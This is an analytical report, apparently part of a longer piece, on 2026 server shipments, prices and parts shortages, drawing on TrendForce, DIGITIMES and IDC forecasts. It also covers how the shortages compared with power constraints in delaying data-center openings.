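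If TrendForce's new forecast for all servers was 16% growth, and AI servers grew 31%, general servers would have to grow 13%, rather than the roughly 10% its April forecast implied. So either "well above" meant a small change, or TrendForce had also become more optimistic about general servers. The second is more likely, since TrendForce mentioned rising demand for both kinds in May.

This may be partly because cloud companies had found other sources of processors. TrendForce noted on 4 June that Arm-based processors designed by AWS and Google were adding to demand, and reported on 9 July that Nvidia and AMD had raised their forecasts for CPU shipments. A cloud company with its own processor doesn't have to wait for Intel, but it must compete for manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

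TrendForce still believed that shortages were holding general servers back. In the 18 June summary, it expected general servers to "rebound" in 2027, once chip plants had added enough advanced capacity. It said little about general servers in later summaries. On 23 July, it said cloud companies' purchases of AI racks had lifted server growth, and on 20 August it again focused on AI.

### Two quarters below expectations

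DIGITIMES was more optimistic than TrendForce had been in April. In May, Hsiao forecast that shipments would grow 19.2%, expecting companies to buy more CPU-based servers to run AI agents. At the beginning of July, DIGITIMES still expected growth of more than 19% (Tu, 2026, *General-purpose server shipments surge, boosting Taiwanese connector makers*).

The results were weaker. All the rates below compare a quarter with the one before it:

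| Quarter of 2026 | DIGITIMES's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | less than 4% | +4% |
| Second | more than 3.8% | +3.8% |
| Third | +2.8% | −0.8% |
| Fourth | +5.5% | not yet known |

DIGITIMES blamed both disappointments on parts shortages. Shipments fell only slightly in the third quarter, but they were about 170,000 servers below the forecast.

Large American cloud companies bought 11.6% more servers in the second quarter than in the first, while shipments from server brands such as Dell fell 5.6%, according to DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026). DIGITIMES said the brands' shipments fell because the brands had more trouble getting parts than the cloud companies did, and because ordinary businesses were less willing to pay higher prices.

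In the third quarter, the cloud companies' purchases also fell, by 1.3%, and the brands' shipments fell by more. DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：美系雲端Arm架構新機發力 4Q26全球伺服器將季增5.5%* (2026) again attributed the brands' decline to both limited supply and higher prices.

DIGITIMES expected shipments to recover to 4.89 million servers in the fourth quarter, the fastest quarterly growth of the year (Lee and Li, 2026, *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*). New Arm-based servers at the American cloud companies would lead the growth, while supply problems limited shipments of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI system. This forecast may be too high, as DIGITIMES's previous two quarterly forecasts were. If it is too high by as much as the third-quarter forecast was, the total for the year will be about 1% lower.

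### How much shipments grew in 2026

DIGITIMES's public summaries don't give a total for 2026, but one can be calculated from its quarterly growth rates. If the fourth-quarter figure of 4.89 million is 5.5% higher than the third quarter's, third-quarter shipments were 4.64 million. The same method gives 4.67 million for the second quarter and 4.50 million for the first, which brings the total for the year to 18.7 million.

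How much growth that represents is less certain, because DIGITIMES's figures for 2025 differ. Early in the year, it counted 15.6 million servers for 2025, which would make the growth 20%. Its May forecast of 19.2% growth to nearly 20 million implies a 2025 total of about 16.7 million, which would make the growth only 12%. Growth of 20% would support the forecast that TrendForce dropped in April, while 12% would support the one that replaced it.

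Neither comparison is reliable, because DIGITIMES seems to have restated its past figures at least once. In August, it expected third-quarter shipments to grow 2.8% and pass five million for the first time. That implies second-quarter shipments of at least 4.86 million, which is at least 4% above the 4.67 million calculated from its November figures. A restatement would also explain the "nearly 20 million" in its May forecast better than generous rounding does.

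A growth rate is only reliable if both years come from the same version of the count. There are two ways to get close to that:

- **Using the older count.** In November 2025, DIGITIMES expected shipments to rise 0.8% in the fourth quarter, to more than four million. They rose 3.6%. If "more than four million" meant 4.0 million to 4.1 million, the actual number was 4.1 million to 4.2 million. Applying the 2026 growth rates to it gives 17.8 million to 18.2 million servers for 2026, or 14–17% more than the 15.6 million of 2025.
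- **Using the count from the middle of 2026.** If 4.86 million servers shipped in the second quarter, the same growth rates give 19.5 million for the year. That is about 17% more than 16.7 million.

Growth of 14–17% is also consistent with the quarterly results. The third-quarter shortfall alone would take about two points off DIGITIMES's 19.2% forecast, and the second quarter was disappointing too. Growth of 20% would mean that the year had beaten the forecast despite these results.

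Shipments must have grown faster in the first half than over the year as a whole, because DIGITIMES's quarterly rates put third-quarter shipments about 11% above a year earlier, and its fourth-quarter forecast implies growth of about 13%.

In October, IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) gave a lower forecast of about 12% growth in shipments for the full year, although IDC was also raising its outlook for general servers. Shipments in the second quarter were 15.4% higher than a year earlier. Stolarski and colleagues called this a "resumption" of growth, which suggests that there was little or none in the first quarter. If first-quarter shipments were flat, second-half shipments would have to grow about 16% for the year to reach 12%. DIGITIMES's figures suggest slower second-half growth than that, so IDC's forecast may be a little high.

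IDC's third-quarter results did not appear to be out by 5 December. IDC published its first- and second-quarter results 10 or 11 weeks after each quarter ended, so the third-quarter results should appear around mid-December.

TrendForce's April figure of 13% therefore falls between IDC's forecast and the estimate from DIGITIMES's data. Neither supports growth of nearly 20%.

### Prices rose faster than shipments

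IDC also measures prices, which rose much faster than the number of servers. The changes for the second quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier, were:

| Type of server | Units | Average price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General servers | +16.7% | +33.5%, to nearly $13,000 | about +56% |
| GPU servers | −10.8% | +43.6%, to nearly $170,200 | +28.1% |
| All servers | +15.4% | about +32% | +52.0% |

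The average general server cost about $3,200 more than a year before, an increase of about a third. Server makers told IDC that the main causes were memory and flash prices and the rationing of parts. The increase is plausible, because the rise in memory prices that TrendForce forecast for the first quarter alone could add almost that much. But the average also rises when customers choose more powerful machines, so the price of the same server may have risen by less.

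IDC's data imply that total shipments of AI servers rose, probably by a little under 10%, even though shipments of GPU servers fell. IDC puts servers with ASICs, such as Google's TPUs, in a separate class called "other accelerated", whose revenue more than tripled to $27.5 billion. Its prices and growth rates imply that shipments in this class rose by more than 100,000 servers, while shipments of GPU servers fell by about 60,000.

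That is much slower than the 31% full-year growth that TrendForce forecast for AI servers. The second quarter may have been unusually slow, or IDC and TrendForce may count large AI systems differently. By IDC's count, general servers grew faster than AI servers that quarter.

IDC and DIGITIMES disagree about when general servers recovered. DIGITIMES saw strong demand for them in the first quarter, but IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports that first-quarter revenue from general servers was slightly lower than a year earlier. Since prices were rising, the number shipped must have fallen. By IDC's count, general server revenue then jumped from about $36 billion in the first quarter to $51 billion in the second.

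Timing may explain part of the difference. DIGITIMES surveys manufacturers, while IDC also collects data from sales channels and buyers, so a server that left a factory in March may not appear in IDC's figures until April or May. Comparing half-years would reduce this problem, but IDC's public releases don't include the number of first-quarter server shipments.

For the full year, IDC expected revenue to grow about 54%, to roughly $700 billion. With shipments up 12%, the average server price would be about 38% higher than in 2025. A company that had budgeted for 100 servers at 2025 prices could buy only about 73 at the higher average price.

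### Which parts held servers back

TrendForce's list of scarce parts in April has only one item in common with all the later ones:

| Source | Period | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | April | circuit boards, processors, power chips, BMCs |
| Seminara and Fernandez | first quarter | memory, flash, processors, hard disks |
| DIGITIMES | second quarter | memory, processors, IC substrates |
| DIGITIMES | third quarter | processors, memory, IC substrates |

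Every list of scarce components includes processors. The shortage of IC substrates, the small boards that carry chips, partly overlaps with the processor shortage, because Intel can't finish a processor without a substrate. Only TrendForce's list leaves out memory, perhaps because TrendForce had already allowed for the memory shortage.

Power chips and BMCs may still have been hard to get, even though neither IDC nor DIGITIMES mentioned them. ASPEED, the main supplier of BMCs, said it couldn't meet demand, and DIGITIMES's lists end with "and other key components". But a builder's output is limited by its largest shortage, and the later evidence suggests that for many builders this was memory or processors.

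Shortages of memory and processors therefore probably caused most of the lost shipments. TrendForce was right that scarce parts would limit shipments, but it gave the most detail about two parts that probably mattered less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because IDC relied heavily on what the big server brands told it and DIGITIMES didn't publish an estimate of the servers lost to each shortage.

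In June, IDC's Seminara and Fernandez wrote that a lack of memory and flash was limiting shipments of general servers. By October, IDC considered both available, but at rising prices, and expected this to continue through at least the second half of 2027.

In the first case, a builder has customers for 1,000 servers but can get memory for only 900. In the second, it can get memory for all 1,000, but the servers become so expensive that customers buy only 900. Too little memory cuts output by 10% in both cases, but in the second, the missing 100 servers don't appear in anyone's backlog, and some of those customers may never come back. DIGITIMES's remarks about businesses balking at higher prices suggest that the second case was happening by the summer.

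Seminara and Fernandez had been more optimistic about those businesses in June, when they said companies were not cutting investment. They may have been writing too early, since average prices kept rising after the first quarter.

The substrate shortage was still worsening at the end of November, according to DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026). Processors and AI accelerators both need substrates, so the shortage could slow shipments of both general and AI servers.

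### More processors, but not enough

In October, TrendForce forecast that shipments of server processors would grow 31% in 2026, despite widespread complaints of a shortage. Shipments can grow during a shortage if demand grows faster. For example, if orders rise 45% and output rises 31%, the shortage gets worse.

Most of the additional processors also came from companies other than Intel and AMD, whose chips use the x86 design and go into most general servers. 蘇 reported TrendForce's estimate that x86 processors made up nearly 90% of the market in 2025 and Arm-based processors a little over 10%. ServerNews' *TrendForce* (2026) gives forecast shares for 2026 of 50% for Intel, 27% for AMD, 12% for Nvidia, 4% for AWS and 3% for Google.

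For every 100 server processors shipped in 2025, 131 shipped in 2026. Intel and AMD's x86 processors made up about 90 of the 100 and about 101 of the 131, so the two companies' combined shipments grew only about 12%. Shipments from all other makers roughly tripled, from 10 to 30.

Nvidia made about 16 of those 30. Many of its processors go into AI racks, on the same boards as its GPUs, so they can't be used to build general servers. Each compute tray in an NVL72 rack has two of these processors. Omdia expected 1.276 million trays in high-density racks in 2026, which would need about 2.6 million processors, up from fewer than a million in 2025.

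Mercury Research also attributed the growth in Arm-based server processors mainly to Nvidia, specifically its Grace chip, according to SendTech Times. Mercury found that shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly double those of a year earlier, but it put Arm's share of the market at only 13.2%. To exceed 20% for the year, as TrendForce expected, Arm would need to average well over 20% in the remaining three quarters. TrendForce may have expected a very strong second half, or the two firms may count processors differently.

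Processors that AWS and Google design for themselves helped supply general servers. TrendForce's percentage shares imply that the two companies accounted for about 9 of the 131 processors in 2026. They use these chips in their own data centers, which helps explain why cloud companies could keep buying more servers while brands that depended on Intel and AMD struggled.

TrendForce said in October that x86 processors were still scarce. Intel couldn't fill its orders because its own plants lacked capacity, and manufacturing and packaging problems had delayed its newer chips. AMD was gaining market share, but limited capacity at TSMC restricted how many more orders it could fill. AMD was more reassuring in November, when it told investors that it had secured the supply it needed for further growth.

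### Servers bought early

Some of the servers that shipped in 2026 may not have been needed until later. In September, Stolarski and colleagues reported that buyers were securing parts and finished servers further in advance to protect against higher prices and rationing. They thought this looked like stockpiling in expectation of parts shortages, not a change in how many servers customers needed.

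Even a modest amount of early buying would raise the growth rate substantially. IDC's figures imply that about four million general servers shipped in the second quarter, some 570,000 more than a year earlier. If customers had bought 5% of those servers early, growth without the early purchases would have been about 11% instead of 16.7%.

The 5% is invented, because IDC did not estimate how many servers customers bought early. Its evidence is also indirect, since buyers who order further ahead may be stockpiling or may just be adjusting to longer lead times. A company that needs servers in December and expects a 40-week wait has to order in February or March, even if it doesn't want any spare machines. A count of servers in storage would settle the question, but neither IDC nor DIGITIMES has published one.

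Shipments should weaken once customers start using any large stockpiles they have built, but the forecasters did not expect that in 2027. In June, TrendForce expected double-digit growth to continue into 2027. In September, MIC forecast that total shipments would rise 12.4% to 18.6 million in 2027 (Lee, 2026, *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion*). That puts 2026 shipments at about 16.5 million, two million fewer than DIGITIMES's figures imply, so MIC evidently counts servers more narrowly.

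DIGITIMES expected 4.65 million AI servers in 2027, up from its estimate of 1.81 million for 2025. That is average growth of about 60% a year. If it happens, AI servers will need far more memory, substrates and processors in 2027, and general servers may stay scarce even without stockpiling.

### Did AI crowd out general servers?

TrendForce explained in April that suppliers were prioritizing AI servers over general servers. IDC's second-quarter results seem at first to contradict this, because general servers grew 16.7%, faster than accelerated servers, and GPU servers declined.

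But AI servers can crowd out general servers even if shipments of general servers don't fall. Suppose a supplier raises its output of a part from 100 to 120, and each general server needs one. Builders of AI servers used to take 20 and now take 30, so the supply left for general servers rises from 80 to 90, or 12.5%. If customers now want 100 general servers, they are 10 short, but there would be enough parts if AI builders still took 20. The higher prices fit this explanation, since customers bought more servers even though they were paying a third more on average.

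Demand for AI accelerators explains some of the part shortages better than others. Memory makers moved wafers from ordinary memory to the kind that AI accelerators use. But accelerators don't compete for space on Intel's older production lines, so Intel's problems would have delayed some general servers in any case.

AI also created much of the demand that suppliers couldn't meet. In August, DIGITIMES said that AI agents had led cloud companies to shift more of their spending from accelerators to CPU-based servers for computing and storage. Without the AI boom, memory would have been easier to get, but customers would also have ordered fewer general servers. The boom may have increased the number of general servers shipped in 2026.

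Large American cloud companies fared better than small buyers. By the third quarter, they were buying about 10% more servers than in the first, while shipments from the server brands had fallen at least 7%. The cloud companies had long-term contracts, their own processors and more money to spend on both kinds of server. A hospital or small manufacturer that bought a few general servers from Dell had none of these advantages, and had to pay the higher price, wait, or keep its old machines.

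## What the shortage meant for data-center construction schedules

General servers are among the last things installed in a data center, and many go into buildings that are already running. The longer lead times of April 2026 could therefore delay a new site's opening only if it was nearly finished and its owner had not yet secured the servers. For most projects, getting electricity took longer than getting any server part.

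### From land to working servers

A developer buys or leases land, asks the local utility for a grid connection and applies for permits. Builders put up the shell, then fill it with transformers, switchgear, backup generators and cooling equipment. Server racks and network cables come last. The whole process can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis report. Many of the steps overlap, so the durations below don't add up to the total:

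| Step | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Grid connection, from request to power | 4 years on average in the United States |
| Large power transformers, from order to delivery | 2–4 years |
| Building the shell | 18–24 months |
| Fitting out the building and installing racks and networks, after the roof is finished | about 5 months |
| General servers ordered in April 2026 from a maker with no stock | about a year |

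The first three rows come from *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026), an American trade article for electrical contractors. The fourth is an assumption that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, makes when it dates sites from satellite images. The last follows from TrendForce's lead times.

The wait for power has grown most. Lovely puts it at 12–18 months in 2022 and seven years today for a 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market. GlobeSt (2026) reports that the very large sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

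Engineers can test a building's power and cooling before any server arrives. They connect a load bank, a set of large heaters that draws as much electricity as the servers will. They also cut the incoming power to check that the batteries and generators take over, according to Giga Energy, which builds prefabricated data centers. Late servers delay only the work that follows, such as connecting the machines and loading their software.

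A data center opens once everything it needs is ready. If the building is due in December, the servers in January and the power in March, the site opens in March. Getting the servers a month sooner wouldn't change that, and a four-month server delay, to May, would push the opening back by only two months.

Large campuses also open in stages. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to start its first phase in March 2026 and finish in September 2027. A late batch of servers would delay only the phase that needed it. Where one company owns the building and another brings the servers, the owner can finish on schedule even if the tenant has no servers to install.

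### Parts ordered on 15 April 2026

The lead times that TrendForce published in April can be turned into dates. Suppose a server maker with no stock and nothing on order had ordered every part that day:

| Part | Lead time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| BMCs | 21–26 weeks | 9 September to 14 October 2026 |
| Power chips (PMICs) | 35–40 weeks | 16 December 2026 to 20 January 2027 |
| Processors and circuit boards | nearly a year | around mid-April 2027 |

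The maker can't start until the bare boards arrive, because it solders the power chips and BMCs to them. If assembly, testing and shipping then take four weeks, the customer gets its servers in mid-May 2027.

The longer wait for power chips made no difference to this maker. At the earlier lead time of 21–26 weeks, the chips would have arrived by 14 October, six months before the processors and boards. Even at 40 weeks, they would have arrived 12 weeks before the other parts. The longer wait hurt makers that already had processors and boards. They could have had their last parts by 14 October at the old lead time, but might have to wait until 20 January at the new one.

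Real server makers hold some stock and order continuously. A maker that always orders processors 26 weeks ahead would have had deliveries due until mid-October. With another six weeks' worth in stock, it would have had enough for 32 weeks of normal production. New orders would have taken 52 weeks to arrive, so it could have run normally until late November and then stopped, or built at about 62% of its usual rate for the full 52 weeks. A maker that ordered a year ahead would have had no gap.

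The shortage's effect on a data center depends on how close the site is to opening. If a site needed servers in November 2026 and its owner ordered them on 15 April from the maker with no stock, they would arrive about six months late. A site that broke ground on 15 April would not be ready until about March 2028, even if its shell took only 18 months to build. Its owner could order servers in early 2027, wait a full year and still have them in time.

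Faster construction leaves less of this slack. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 American projects due in 2025, found that the median building time had fallen by five months. If construction shrinks from 20 months to 15 while the wait for servers grows from six months to 12, the owner must order servers within three months of breaking ground instead of 14. In 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first phase of a New Jersey site in four months. With a one-year wait for servers, the customer for such a site would have to order them eight months before construction began.

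### Large clouds, small clouds and other businesses

The example fits a small buyer better than a large one. The big American cloud companies had supply agreements and their own processors. They also run many sites, so if one building is late, they can send its servers to another that is ready. The shortage was more likely to slow the growth of their ordinary cloud services than to leave a new building empty.

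Smaller cloud companies, many of them "neoclouds" that specialize in renting out AI computing, depend more on each site than larger ones do. An operator that misses an agreed delivery date may have to pay its customer, according to Sifted. But in December 2025, TrendForce expected problems with power or funding, rather than server parts, to delay smaller operators and government projects.

Funding matters because electrical equipment makers want money up front. Knuhtsen and colleagues heard that buyers of on-site power systems now usually prepay 10–15% to keep their place in the queue. On a $200 million system, that is $20–30 million, paid long before the site earns revenue.

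These companies could get AI servers more easily than electricity. Stolarski and colleagues found that demand was spreading from the hyperscalers to neoclouds, government-backed AI programs and other businesses. Many of these customers buy from server brands. Dell's server revenue rose 165% year over year in the second quarter, which IDC attributed to record AI orders. The brands' total shipments were falling at the time, but a brand can earn far more from fewer machines if more of them are AI servers.

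Ordinary businesses waited longest for general servers, and some balked at the price, but most of their purchases don't involve construction. If a bank's 200 replacement servers are six months late, it keeps using the old ones, and the wait delays a software upgrade rather than a building. Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro also thought customers might have brought some spending forward to avoid price increases, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*.

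### Why an AI data center needs general servers

An AI data center needs general servers as well as AI servers. General servers handle storage and the work around each request, as TrendForce described in January. They also run agents' tools, check who is logging in, assign jobs to the accelerators and monitor for faults.

The accelerators may not get data fast enough to stay busy if the storage servers are late, and delays to the servers that run agents' tools leave the models waiting between steps. Suppose a site's AI servers can support 10,000 agents at once, but its general servers can hold only 6,000 of the sandboxes where agents run their tools. The site can then run only 6,000 agents, and 40% of its AI capacity is idle unless the owner finds other work for it.

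Leaving AI servers idle is expensive. At IDC's average prices for the second quarter, 1,000 GPU servers cost about $170 million and 100 general servers about $1.3 million. If the GPU servers lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for one month wastes $2.8 million, more than twice the price of the 100 general servers. An owner short of general servers would therefore pay well above the usual price, take them from another site or rent them from a cloud company. This may be why no public report of an AI data center opening late for lack of general servers has turned up.

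The shortage could also delay AI installations at existing data centers by keeping old servers in use. Suppose 5,000 new general-purpose servers that use 600 watts each can replace 10,000 old ones that use 400 watts each. Replacing them frees one megawatt, enough for seven AI racks of 140 kilowatts each. Until the new servers arrive, the site has no power for those racks, even if the racks are ready.

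### Waiting for electricity

According to IDC's Stolarski and colleagues, by September the pace of AI deployments increasingly depended on power, cooling and facility readiness, as well as chip and memory supplies. Stolarski expected power and facilities to become "as binding as component supply".

On 30 November, DIGITIMES reported that a huge stock of unfinished AI systems had built up in North America because data centers lacked electricity. This is stronger evidence that power was the tighter limit, at least there. If equipment is already waiting for power, delivering more equipment won't open those sites any sooner. DIGITIMES's free summary doesn't give the size of the stock.

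The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie also considered electricity the biggest obstacle in the United States. In August, proposed data centers needing about 600 gigawatts were still looking for power, while only 183 gigawatts' worth had signed agreements with utilities, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. Many of these proposals will never be built, so the 600 gigawatts greatly overstates the real demand. The wait for step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's voltage to that of the grid, averaged more than three years.

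Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. BNEF, another energy research firm, found that many were building gas plants on site to use until they were connected to the grid, according to Latitude Media. BNEF also concluded in July that more than enough chip manufacturing was under way to meet demand. That is hard to reconcile with what Intel and DIGITIMES were saying about processors at the time, though BNEF may have meant mainly AI chips, or the longer term.

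### Limited supplies of Vera Rubin

Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems were scarce too. In August, Taiwanese server makers were still waiting for volume production and were filling the gap with older Nvidia systems, custom ASIC servers and general servers (Lee, 2026, *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*). Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of the systems in its third fiscal quarter, from August to October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that this would be about a fifth of Nvidia's data-center revenue and its fastest start for any product. But in November, Lee and Li reported that supply was limited.

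The cause is less clear. AsiaAI.FYI's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin* (2026), a summary of a Korean news report, blamed a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The lack of IC substrates may also have contributed.

A shortage of AI systems can delay a data center's opening more easily than a shortage of general servers, because the owner may have designed the whole building around one model. Installing an older system instead can mean changing the power and cooling. Changes by the manufacturer can also cause delays. Core Scientific, which builds data centers for the AI cloud company CoreWeave, partly blamed delays on having to redesign its infrastructure after problems with Nvidia's GB200, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

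### Projects that ran late

In February, the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) listed power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition as the obstacles, but did not list servers.

Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute the estimate because it counts projects that were never likely to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1% in the six months to June, and its forecast for leased data centers changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to criticize rival ones. But SynMax also considered only about 200 of the nearly 600 projects announced for 2026 likely to open that year. Those 200 projects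 had around 10 gigawatts of capacity, out of more than 30 gigawatts announced.

Those six months include the spring, when lead times for server parts jumped. If the jump had seriously slowed construction, SemiAnalysis would probably have cut its forecast by more. However, the forecast covers data-center capacity, not installed servers, so it might not show that a hall opened half-empty.

The best-documented delays had other causes:

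| Project | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle and STACK, New Mexico | SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029 | permits, a gas pipeline and local opposition |
| Nscale, Loughton, England | sufficient grid power moved from the end of 2026 to the 2030s | lack of grid capacity |
| OpenAI's Stargate UK | paused in April 2026 | energy costs and regulation |
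| Nebius, New Jersey | first 50 megawatts finished in early 2026 instead of September 2025 | late equipment and slow installation |
| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | missed its target for the end of 2025 | permits, the GB200 redesign, weather and construction problems |

The OpenAI entry comes from the BBC's *OpenAI pauses UK data centre deal over energy costs and regulation*, and the three American cases from Knuhtsen and colleagues.

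In New Mexico, the developers wanted to power the site with two gas-fired plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that one could emit 521 tons and the other 388. In April, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right about the pipeline, the site could miss that date even if every server is ready.

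Nscale, a British AI cloud company, had already postponed the opening of its Loughton data center to early 2027 to get Nvidia's latest processors, according to Eastern Eye. It then learned that the site would not get its power until the 2030s, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). The grid could therefore delay the site by years, compared with months for the chips. In October, Microsoft, the only announced customer, pulled out. Reuters gave no reason for the decision, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), so the lack of power is only a likely explanation.

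This sample is biased toward huge AI sites because journalists and analysts follow them. Companies don't announce when a few hundred general servers arrive months late.

Delays were also common before the shortage. Historically, about 72% of data centers due to open within a year did so on time, according to Goldman Sachs. In 2025, 26% of the 110 projects that Sightline tracked were late, Latitude Media reports. A delay rate of about a quarter for projects due in 2026 would be no worse than usual.

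### Bigger budgets and more expensive servers

Delays did not stop the cloud companies from raising their budgets. The forecasts made from late April onward cover different groups of companies and kinds of spending, but all are very high:

| Forecast made | Coverage | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Alphabet | $180–190 billion | significantly more |
| April | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $725 billion | none given |
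| June | all data centers, by Dell'Oro | over $1 trillion | none given |
| August | nine large cloud companies, by TrendForce | over $886.7 billion | about $1.3 trillion |

The April figures come from Fortune (2026) and Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026), the June figure from IEEE ComSoc, and the August figures from Evertiq. TrendForce had estimated the same nine companies' spending at about $830 billion in May, so it raised its estimate by nearly 7% in three months.

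Some of the extra money pays for the same machines at higher prices. Most types of memory chip cost at least four times as much as a year earlier, according to Deloitte, and Fung expected memory and storage prices to remain a major source of spending growth all year. IDC's average prices for the second quarter had risen 33.5% for general servers and 43.6% for GPU servers. At those prices, a company that raised its budget for each type by 30% would get about 3% fewer general servers and 9% fewer GPU servers than the year before.

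TrendForce expected spending by the nine largest cloud companies to grow about 90% in 2026. If they had raised spending on general servers in proportion, they could have bought about 42% more of them even at the higher prices. The market as a whole grew far more slowly. The companies probably put most of the extra money into AI servers, buildings and power equipment, and probably also couldn't get the general servers they were willing to pay for. The public figures don't separate the two effects.

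Much of the spending on buildings and power equipment in 2026 is for sites that will open in 2027 or later and will also need servers. *Global server demand is set to stay strong through 2027* (Tu, July 2026) warned of longer lead times and new bottlenecks. In 2026, delays in getting electricity gave many owners extra time to find servers. If many of the waiting sites get power at around the same time, they will all need servers then, and a shortage of parts could delay more openings than it did in 2026.
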